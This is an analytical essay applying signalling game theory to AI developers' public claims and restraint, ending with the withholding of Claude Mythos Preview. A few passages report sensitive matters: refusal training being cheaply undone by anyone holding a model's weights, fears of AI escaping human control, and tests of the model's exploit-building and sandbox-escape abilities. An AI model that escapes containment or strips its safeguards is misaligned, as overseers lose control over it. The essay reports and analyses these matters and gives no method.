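With more than two states, a public statement can be partly informative. Farrell and Gibbons note that with three, the sender may be able to reveal one and leave the other two indistinguishable. A developer might credibly announce that its safeguards add less than a month to each release, and otherwise say only that they add a month or more. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible types and found cases in which both receivers can learn something in private although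 no public claim is credible. That cannot happen with two states, where subversion always involves one audience that the sender would also mislead in private. Even with three types, if the sender would be fully honest with each audience in private, it would also be honest in public, because the gains add up as before. McLean's cases must therefore involve at least one audience that learns only part of the truth in private.

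Whether a regulator should ask a developer about its safeguards in private or in public depends on which case applies. Under subversion, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to inform one audience privately and tell the other nothing, so a regulator would learn more from a confidential briefing than from a hearing. Under mutual discipline, the regulator should insist on a public answer, because a briefing would reveal nothing and a developer that wanted to stay vague might well offer one.

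Farrell and Gibbons do not work out what an audience should infer from the choice of a private meeting. If developers asked for confidential briefings only when their safeguards were heavy, an investor who heard that a briefing had taken place would know that the safeguards were heavy, even though the developer had hoped to keep this from him.

### When one audience's response is the price of convincing another

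Farrell and Gibbons point out that a firm may want the stock market to think its profits are high, but its tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports, whatever the tax office believes. Reporting a profit therefore differs from cheap talk, which affects the speaker only through what listeners conclude from it.

*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that raises money while another uninformed party, such as a competitor, looks on. The terms of the deal may reveal what the firm knows about itself. The competitor's reaction then changes the firm's profits, so the value of what investors are buying depends on how much the deal reveals. After setting aside outcomes that rest on implausible beliefs, the paper finds that the rest maximise the firm's expected gross profit, averaged over its possible types. Types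 therefore pool if that average is at least as high when the competitor stays in doubt, and separate if it is lower.

For example, suppose a developer needs 4 from investors to pay for a year of safety testing, and outsiders think it equally likely to be close to a strong model or far from one. If the deal reveals which, a competitor will race a developer that is close, which then earns 20, and relax about one that is far away, which earns 12. The average is 16. If both types accept the same deal, the competitor races less hard than it would against a developer it knew was close, and the two types earn 25 and 11, which averages 18. Investors then need 4/18 of the company to get their money back on average. The original owners keep about 19.4 if they are close and 8.6 if they are far away, compared with 16 and 8 under a revealing deal. Both types therefore prefer the same deal, so outsiders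 can't tell from the year of testing whether the developer is close to a strong model.

The result changes if the competitor assumes the worst and races at full speed whenever it is unsure. In that case, a developer that is close earns 20 whether or not it pools, and one that is far away earns perhaps 8 by pooling. The average under pooling falls to 14, below 16, so the types separate. The competitor's response removes the developer's reason to be ambiguous, but it also means the competitor races more often than it needs to.

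A regulated utility, such as an electricity company, faces a problem closer to the developer's problem with its safeguards. It wants the commission that sets its prices to think its costs are high, so that it can charge more, but it wants investors to think its costs are low. *Capital structure with countervailing incentives* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1997) shows that such a firm need not waste money to make a signal credible, because accepting a bad response from one audience can convince the other.

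In a simplified version with invented figures, a low-cost utility is worth 100 and a high-cost one 80. If a low-cost utility passed for a high-cost one, the higher price would make it worth 105, but investors would buy its new shares as if the whole firm were worth 80. Selling a fraction α of the firm would leave its original owners with

105(1 − α) + 80α = 105 − 25α.

When α is more than a fifth, this is less than the 100 they would get by being honest. A high-cost utility can therefore prove that its costs are high by selling more than a fifth of itself. Similarly, a developer that exaggerated the burden of its safeguards just before selling shares would get too little for the shares. An official might reasonably give more weight to a complaint about that burden made just before a sale than to the same complaint made a month after it.

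The full model is less encouraging. The commission also raises prices for firms with large debts, to save them from bankruptcy, so firms like to borrow. Spiegel and Spulber find that for medium-sized projects the types can separate, with low-cost firms borrowing all they need and high-cost firms selling shares. For the largest projects the types pool, because a firm that revealed its type would lose more with one audience than it gained with the other. They suggest that this pooling could explain why the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani found no sizeable effect of debt on the value of American electric utilities in the 1950s. But the finding also fits Miller and Modigliani's own theory that the way a firm finances itself does not affect its value. The effect of project size depends on the commission's fear of bankruptcy, so there is little reason to expect it in AI.

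A harsh audience can also block a signal meant for another audience. Spiegel and Wilkie (1996) studied regulated firms that invest heavily to convince the capital market that future demand will be high. They found that this may work only under certain conditions, including a lenient regulatory climate.

### A signal that one audience rewards and another punishes

*An Economic Analysis of "Acting White"* (Austen-Smith and Fryer, 2005) examines the taunt in its title, which some Black American students report hearing from peers who think they study too hard. In the model, students choose how much education to get, and employers treat education as a sign of ability and pay more for it. The peer group wants members who will stand by it in hard times, and doesn't object to education itself. Loyal students get more out of belonging, so they are more willing to give up income for it, and getting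 little education becomes a way to prove their loyalty.

If either ability or loyalty were public knowledge, students of different ability would choose different levels of education, and the group would accept only loyal students. When both are hidden, loyal students of middling ability all choose the same low level of education, so employers can't tell them apart, and the group accepts them. Some of the least able may choose even lower levels, which vary with their ability. The most able would lose too much income by choosing so little education, so they choose levels that reveal their ability. The group reasons well from what it can see, but it misreads these students and rejects them along with the disloyal, though they would have been loyal too.

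AI developers might face similar pressure from an industry association that lobbies against a licensing law. Suppose officials reward visible safety work with contracts. The association suspects that a member who gives up no contracts for the group will stop opposing the law when it comes to a vote, though it doesn't object to safety work itself. On this model, many developers would do the same modest amount of visible safety work, and only the most skilled would do much more and leave the association. Larger contracts would lead more developers to leave. Austen-Smith and Fryer find that when the outside reward rises, those who stay in the group may invest even less than before, which would widen the gap between them and the developers who leave.

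The evidence for the model comes from schools and is disputed. Austen-Smith and Fryer describe surveys with conflicting results, and they grant that most of the model's implications also fit other theories of how people sort themselves into groups.

If AI developers were pooling, they would all publish much the same safety policy. They would also do this if they really were alike, or if they had copied a good policy from each other. An outsider could better distinguish these explanations by comparing public policies with confidential records. If the records differ widely and the policies don't, the companies are probably writing their policies to suit an audience.

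### Audiences that watch each other

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the regulator and investors listen only to the developer, but real audiences also learn from one another. *Proving Approval*, a study of bank dividends, models a bank that needs its regulator's permission to pay one. The regulator has private information about the bank's health, so investors treat a dividend as evidence of what the regulator knows. A bank may then pay a dividend only to show that the regulator approved it, which could leave the bank with less to lend and make it riskier. If governments licensed AI models, investors would similarly take a release as evidence that officials had found nothing wrong. A developer that chose to hold back a model could look as if its application had failed, and it might release the model to avoid that impression.

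Audiences may also compete with each other. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies advice given by AI systems, not statements by developers, but one of its examples applies to both. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1. If only one player picks the right place, she keeps it all, and if both or neither do, they share it equally. Without information, each gets 1/2 on average. If only one player knows where the treasure is, she always finds it but has to share it half the time, so she averages 3/4. If both know, each averages 1/2 again.

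A true and credible public statement can therefore be useless to the audience it was meant to help. A developer that discovers a dangerous way to misuse its model faces this problem, because a detailed warning would inform attackers as well as defenders. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the truth helps the defender but revealing all of it doesn't. So a vague warning may be meant to keep details from attackers rather than to please two audiences at once, and a sceptic should consider who else would have read those details.

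Finally, the models assume that everyone agrees about what game they are playing. Rosenstock observes that even a shared understanding of the possible states and messages is a substantial assumption. Disagreement about the sender's gains can do just as much damage. In the case of mutual discipline, the developer's gains are 3 and −1 with the regulator and −2 and 2 with the investors. If the regulator mistakenly thinks that the investors' confidence is worth 4 to the developer, not 2, he will conclude that a developer with heavy safeguards would gain 3 and lose 4 by admitting it, and so would always claim to have light ones. He will then ignore the developer's claim and decide on the exemption from his prior alone.

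The developer's statements now affect only the investors, so it always claims light safeguards. If the investors know its true gains but have not noticed that the regulator has stopped listening, they will keep believing it and may put money into a developer that is much slower than it claims. The regulator hears the developer claim light safeguards every time, as he predicted. He cannot see that the developer would have told the truth if he had been willing to believe it.

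## How rival firms and states read restraint

When a developer slows down, its rivals have to decide whether to slow down too, and they could lose a great deal by misjudging its motive. Suppose two developers each choose between slowing down and racing. For each of them, slowing down together is worth 4, racing while the other slows down is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Both would most like to slow down together. But if p is the probability that the other developer will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A developer should therefore slow down only when

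4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 2/3.

A firm or state that has no wish to exploit anyone will still race if it thinks there is an even chance that its rival will slow down.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. If racing while the other slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, a developer would have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and race whatever it expected the other to do. It would still gain by persuading the other to slow down, so it would praise a joint slowdown as warmly as a developer that meant to take part. Rivals therefore can't learn much from praise alone, and a developer that wants a joint slowdown needs another way to raise their confidence to two thirds.

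### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

Reassurance is an attempt to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm or exploit it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, contrasts it with coercive bargaining, in which one side tries to win a larger share of something in dispute by convincing the other that it would rather fight than give way. A state that wants to reassure has reason to exaggerate how well its goals fit with its rival's, while a state that is bargaining has reason to exaggerate how badly they clash.

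Restraint can help a country that is trying to reassure a rival but hurt one that is bargaining with it. Suppose the American government makes its developers delay their best models by six months. If Chinese officials think the United States is trying to reassure them, they will ask whether an aggressive country would have accepted the delay. If they think the two countries are bargaining over who writes the rules for AI, they may conclude that the Americans are struggling and hold out for better terms. They may not know which is happening, and both may be happening at once. Yoder points out that the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while remaining unsure whether China wants to uphold or overturn the rules of the world economy. Even a threat needs some reassurance to work, because "stop or I'll shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save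 him.

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than showing resolve, partly because power shifts. A country that is growing stronger has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, but some observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid opposition while its economy grew. In bargaining, shifting power makes resolve easier to show, since a rising state that is already willing to fight will be even more willing once it is stronger. A country that leads in AI can also be a rising one if its models might soon give it far more power. Its good behaviour today is then weak evidence of how it would behave with those models.

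Honest senders may also find reassurance too risky. A peaceful country that gives up weapons to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to its other neighbours, and a developer that slowed down to reassure OpenAI might lose customers to Google. By contrast, a leader who publicly vows to defend a territory, and means it, never suffers the penalty for breaking the vow. If honest senders can risk only small gestures of reassurance, dishonest ones can easily copy them.

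The receiver may not know which of the sender's goals explains an act. Yoder's example is China's pursuit of territory in the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, national identity, military power or control of shipping. The United States has much more to fear from the last two, so China has a reason to cite the others whatever its real aim. A suspicious receiver can also be wrong. In the late nineteenth century the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere, but once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' remaining goals were largely compatible.

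Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance, and he grants that how often states use each kind of signal is an empirical question. One remedy he discusses is for the receiving state to always take some limited precautions against a rising state, however well that state behaves. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of a state's intentions.

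### What would make American restraint credible

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened adversary might attack first to stop the United States gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but fear of it could be dangerous even if it isn't. Restraint in their sense concerns how a government intends to use AI, not how fast it develops it. A government could plan to dominate its rivals, or intend them no harm, whether it slows its AI programme or races ahead.

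Money spent up front is a poor signal of restraint in this case. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to a restrained United States. It would be worth 150 to an aggressive United States, which would also gain 100 from dominating its rivals later. The aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that the restrained one would pay to look peaceful. Patell and Guest find the same flaw in ongoing costs that the government has to pay whatever it does.

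A more promising option is a penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise, because a restrained government never incurs it. In this example, a penalty above 100 would remove an aggressive government's reason to attack. But a country that had gained overwhelming power might be impossible to punish. If the chance of enforcing the penalty were only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds once domination is within reach.

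Public disapproval is the most familiar penalty for breaking an assurance, but the evidence on it is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible. Even if Takei is right, voters might forgive a president who gained a great deal by breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore think putting assets in escrow, to be forfeited if the United States broke its word, would be better than relying on reputation, although escrow has little precedent and the assets might have to be enormous.

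The government could also try to make an attack impossible by building only AI systems that cannot carry one out or that refuse to help. An adversary would then have to verify both that the systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no secret ones. To check for secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. An AI system that does only ordinary research might still invent something with military uses, or help to build a successor without the same limits.

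For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and limits built into hardware, which might take several years to develop. They expect each measure to be inadequate alone but think that several together might be enough, especially since an adversary is unlikely to be sure that the worst will happen. Suppose China thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 0.5 chance that America would get it if so, and a 0.4 chance that America would then use it to destroy China's independence. The risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. If China would attack only when the risk exceeded 0.08, America could prevent the attack by lowering China's last estimate to 0.3, which reduces the risk to 0.075.

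After DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to work by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. If Chinese officials still think this way, they will judge Anthropic's restraint partly by what they expect of the American government. Even if Anthropic slows its own training, it can't promise how a future president would use a lead in AI.

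### How people judge an adversary's concessions

The models above assume that rivals interpret evidence without prejudice. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether people do, using two survey experiments on members of the American public. The experiments concerned the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people accept information that fits their overall beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't.

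But a split in opinion does not by itself prove prejudice, because two careful people can also draw opposite conclusions if they disagree about what a hostile Iran would have done. The job applicant and the official split over a developer's press conference in the same way. Whatever the cause of the split, a concession may persuade only the trusting officials in a rival government, and it will change little if the suspicious ones make the decisions.

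People may also respond more readily to hostile acts than to friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on negativity bias among Americans, found that people believed a state was hostile when it mobilised a small part of its army, but didn't believe it was conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. If rivals judge AI developers the same way, one new data centre could undo the effect of a long delay.

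The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger studied a related bias they called reactive devaluation, in which people value a proposal less because an adversary made it. In one experiment from this line of work, Americans judged the same disarmament proposal less favourably when they thought it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev than from Ronald Reagan.

Some devaluation is reasonable. Suppose a Chinese official reads an unsigned proposal for limits on AI training and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is fair to China and a 30 per cent chance that it hides a disadvantage. He then learns that an American company wrote it. He believes the company would put forward a fair proposal with probability 0.5 and an unfair one with probability 0.9. His belief that the proposal is fair should fall to

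(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.56.

Only a larger drop would be a sign of bias. If the official can check every term himself, any drop is harder to justify, because he then learns little from the author's identity that he couldn't learn from the text.

The public does not decide how governments respond to an AI slowdown, but politicians may not respond very differently from the public. Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. With Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, he ran three large experiments on group decisions and found groups just as prone as individuals to biases such as reactive devaluation. Giving groups a hierarchy or a more diverse membership did little to reduce these biases. In a later experiment with Wayne, Mukaigawara and Holmes, groups began with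 a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and then changed it less in response to new information.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that costly signals affected how they judged an adversary's resolve. How credible these politicians found the signals depended on their general attitude to foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. This suggests that costly signals can help senders look tough, but it doesn't show that the same politicians would believe a peaceful gesture. Empathy doesn't reliably reduce suspicion either. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that taking the other country's perspective could often lead Chinese and American respondents to favour escalation.

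These experiments all concern foreign policy, so they apply less directly to companies. Executives can check a competitor's claims against its products, its prices and the accounts of former employees, and a wrong guess may cost them money within months. Reactive devaluation seems the most likely of these effects to carry over, because a company has good reason to be suspicious of a competitor's proposal and may also be biased against it.

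### Beijing's response to the September essay

Chinese state media responded to Amodei's essay within two days. On 14 September China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily compared their companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as Laurie Chen reported for Reuters. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

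The same day, an official Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework in which it warned that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and called for vigilance about whether it might escape human control. Amodei had given much the same danger as his first reason for slowing down. The framework appeared only two days after his essay, so the body had probably written most of it beforehand and reached its view independently. Chinese critics therefore had some reason, from their own country's experts, to believe that Amodei's fear was real.

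But Amodei could have been sincere about the danger and still have wanted to hold China back, and his essay openly argued for both. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". A Chinese official could see that the plan would hurt China without guessing at a hidden motive. The plan favoured the United States, and Yoder notes that an arms-control agreement reassures a rival only if it favours the rival, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself.

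A developer sincerely worried about safety might also want chip controls, because a country with a twelve-month lead can spend six months testing a model and stay ahead, while a country with a one-month lead cannot. Amodei's demand for chip controls is therefore weak evidence that his fear was feigned. It is much stronger evidence that he did not mean to treat China as an equal partner, which was the question that mattered most in Beijing. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, pointed out that Amodei accepted an eventual need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen America's lead.

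The longest version of the hostile case appeared in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Its reporters argued that a company that truly wanted slower progress would act accordingly, and they listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. The deals are awkward for Anthropic, but they don't show that the essay was a trick. Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, and a developer that doubted whether the others would agree would keep buying computing power, since slowing down alone is the worst outcome in a stag hunt. But the contracts do give Anthropic a new reason not to slow down later, because it will have to pay for the computers whether or not it uses them.

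*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who were suspicious of the slowdown. Li Yong, a trade researcher, saw it as a sign of weakness, a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, saw it as both an attempt to hold China back and a trick. He said American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because staying ahead was getting harder, and that "no company will actually slow down". In effect, he claimed that American developers have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

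The experts in Qi's article also argued that the American officials who opposed a slowdown and the executives who proposed one both wanted to contain China. They may be right, since people who want to stay ahead of China can disagree about how to do it. But if the experts would interpret both a call to slow down and a refusal as containment, neither is evidence for it. Their conclusion must rest on something else, such as the chip controls, which an American who wanted to reassure China would be less likely to support.

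Some Chinese reactions also treated Amodei as if he spoke for Washington. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took his essay as fresh evidence that America was seeking "technological hegemony", although President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before her article appeared. A chief executive's essay is poor evidence of government policy when the president disagrees with its main proposal. The inference was sounder on export controls, because Amodei was asking the government to continue and strengthen an existing policy.

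Chinese officials also have historical reasons for suspicion. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations used the language of "strategic stability" in arms-control talks while trying to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour, by limiting the Soviet Union's advantages in numbers and leaving America's advantages in high technology unrestricted. A Soviet negotiator who suspected a bid for superiority would have been largely right. But Patell and Guest cite work by Payne on periods in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

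### Support and dissent among American companies

Several of Anthropic's American competitors supported the essay. Musk, who runs xAI and SpaceX, posted "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI would adopt similar steps, as the Global Times reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call to slow down. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed.

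China Daily saw the support as proof of coordination, but rivals could agree for other reasons. They may have seen the same dangers in their own models, noticed that a joint slowdown would protect their positions, or decided that endorsing a plan that binds nobody yet carries little risk. Musk's three words committed him to nothing, while Altman's promise is better evidence because breaking it could embarrass OpenAI. Still, both companies had promised to give outside evaluators access, which does not require either to slow down.

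Commercial interest easily explains Huang's dissent. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales, and stricter export controls would keep it out of the Chinese market. He might also sincerely believe that the danger is exaggerated. Meta's interest depends on whether Zuckerberg thinks it is behind, because limits on the speed of progress could make it harder for a trailing company to catch up, whereas a leading company would have less to lose. Musk is harder to classify. He competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power and might pay less if it trained fewer models.

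An observer who discounts Huang's dissent because he profits from fast progress should also discount support from companies that would profit from a joint slowdown. Statements from either side would be more informative if they went against the speaker's interests. The clearest examples would be a leading developer accepting a limit before its competitors did, or a trailing developer agreeing to a limit that kept it behind.

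### The Claude model that Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year and quickly attracted millions of users. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers the following March. In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted the delay as a costly signal, because they thought Anthropic had given up an early advantage to avoid encouraging a race. They contrasted its decision with the release of ChatGPT, which seemed to have pushed other companies to hurry.

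Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023. The New York Times reported the next month that Altman had complained to her that the report was critical of OpenAI and favourable to Anthropic. He reportedly told colleagues that the report could harm OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. His complaint shows that praise for one developer's restraint can damage a competitor that released its own model, even if the developer never intended this. The competitor then has a reason to dispute the praise whether or not it is deserved, so Altman's complaint does not show that the favourable reading of Anthropic was wrong.

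By delaying, Anthropic missed the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did. A small company might also have waited because its model was unreliable or it lacked the computers to serve millions of people. Caution remains a plausible explanation, and Anthropic gave it as a reason, but observers can't infer from ChatGPT's later success how much Anthropic thought it was giving up.

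Some people who follow the industry suspect that the delay in releasing Claude helped start the race it was meant to avoid. In their account, OpenAI employees saw or heard about Claude, were impressed, and hurried to release their own chatbot. The claim is unproven, and one person who proposed it gave it only about a 30 per cent chance. OpenAI had its own language models and could have decided to release ChatGPT without knowing about Claude. Even if the claim is true, OpenAI was responsible for its own decision, and a public launch of Claude in the summer might have started the race sooner.

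Anthropic's delay could have reassured OpenAI's staff only if they had heard about Claude. Even then, they would have known that a competitor had a good chatbot and that the market was still open, and they could not have been sure how long Anthropic would wait. Given the payoffs in the opening example, OpenAI would have held ChatGPT back only if it had been at least two-thirds confident that Anthropic would keep waiting too.

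## When withholding a model is read as advertising

In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude model without saying so publicly. On 7 April 2026 it said it was holding back another, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was too good at breaking into computers for general release. It published more than 240 pages about the model. Within a week critics called the announcement marketing, and the head of Anthropic's main competitor later did too.

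### How a warning can sell a product

When a developer calls a model too dangerous to release, it claims both to be careful and to have built something powerful. Customers and journalists may care only about the power. In an essay for The Ringer quoted by ayjay (2026), Brian Phillips pointed out that Ford's chief executive doesn't launch a pickup truck with speeches about how many people it will kill. Phillips thought AI companies talk this way because they are selling investors a story about world-changing power, and a tool that only saves people some trouble would not support a trillion-dollar valuation.

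The comparison with trucks leaves out one reason why the tactic might work. A truck's deadliness doesn't help its buyer, but the skills that let a model break into software also help it write and repair software. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking could therefore help a company choose a programming assistant, if the warning is true.

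Like most advertisers, a developer that sells a model it has overpraised has to worry that customers will soon find out. If it withholds the model, its claims can go untested for months. But honest developers' warnings are also usually hard to check if they come early enough to be useful. Developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future ones months ahead, so they often warn about progress that outsiders can't see, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in September.

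Some critics are also suspicious of system cards, the reports that developers publish on their models' abilities and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), these reports resemble drug companies' side-effect disclosures, except that AI companies publish them voluntarily, and a frightening anecdote may be the best advertising there is. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included one such anecdote but left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. If the press rewards frightening stories, an audience that judges developers by their warnings may mostly learn which developer handles the press best, a case of what Frankel and Kartik call muddled information.

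### Telling advertising from caution

Publicity and profit fit both motives, but some other observations favour one of them.

| Observation | Motive it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find the model ordinary | Advertising | A worried developer would have tested its own claim first |
| The developer lets no outsider test the model | Advertising | Testers can examine a model without its going on sale |
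| It soon sells the same abilities without new safeguards | Advertising | The danger has not changed |
| It gives up large sales for little publicity | Caution | An advertiser would lose by this |
| It publishes failures that make the model look weaker | Caution | They spoil the advertisement |
| Large companies get access first | Neither | They run software worth protecting, and they are also good customers |
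| It later releases the model with safeguards | Neither | Both kinds of developer want to sell it eventually |

None of these signs is conclusive. An advertiser might admit to a few small failures to seem honest, and a sincere developer might refuse outside testers because it fears someone will steal the model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text, but declined to publish the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* points out that Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, still worked at OpenAI then. OpenAI first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in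 a model), then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Critics complained that OpenAI had given journalists an alarming story about GPT-2 while stopping other researchers from checking it. Outsiders could test part of the claim on the smaller versions OpenAI had released, and in August 2019 two recent graduates published a model the same size as the one it was still withholding. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. Until then, OpenAI had released only weaker versions, so the finding could not show whether the delay had been necessary.

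In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the worry highly reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what it had built. On that view GPT-2 was a sincere false alarm, but even a sincere false alarm makes the next warning less believable. ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) reports that Phillips, writing about Mythos, remarked that the industry had used the "too dangerous to release" line before.

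### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's fear about Mythos Preview was more specific than OpenAI's fear of what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help, including zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

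In one test, Mythos Preview had to build working attacks from crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work, but Mythos Preview did it very reliably. However, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains an attack, and almost every successful run used the same two bugs, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real programs, Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent.

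Anthropic also published results that a pure advertisement would have left out. Outside testers reported that the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network and that it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Some of Anthropic's staff had claimed that the model made major research contributions on its own, but the company investigated and found that these contributions were smaller or different than claimed. It also concluded that catastrophic risks from the model, such as help with biological weapons, remained low.

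Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Choosing to withhold it anyway counts in Anthropic's favour, but when a company does more than its rules require, outsiders have no standard for judging whether it would do so again.

Anthropic still let some people use the model. Its staff had used an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. The review was the first of its kind. In April Anthropic gave access to a group of partners called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their software. Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits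 for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

The donations are a plain cost, but the credits are harder to assess because they also give some of the world's largest software buyers a free trial. Sam Altman of OpenAI compared the arrangement to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling chosen customers a bomb shelter for $100 million. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he granted that some of the safety concerns were real but thought "fear-based marketing" was probably the best way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. Altman was competing for the same customers, so he had a reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

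### What the critics wanted to see

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, raised a more technical objection the day after the announcement, when she told NBC News that Anthropic had left out many details needed to verify its claims. She then told The Observer that the company had given neither a false-positive rate nor a comparison with existing automated security tools. She told The Guardian that the restricted release stopped independent experts from evaluating the claims, and that Mythos was a "strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The AI Now Institute has collected these statements.

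Her request for a false-positive rate was reasonable. A program that flagged every line of code as dangerous would catch every flaw but be useless. If a tool reports 1,000 flaws and 900 are real, its users waste 100 checks, but if only 50 are real, they waste 950. Without a comparison with an older, cheaper tool, readers also could not tell how many of the flaws that tool would have found.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities. Davi Ottenheimer pointed out in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the blog flyingpenguin, that this figure appears in the launch material but not in the system card, whose cybersecurity chapter contains no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

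Anthropic later released some of the missing numbers, and Ottenheimer listed them. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 and found that 90.6 per cent were real. Anthropic had disclosed 530 flaws to the software's makers, who had patched 75.

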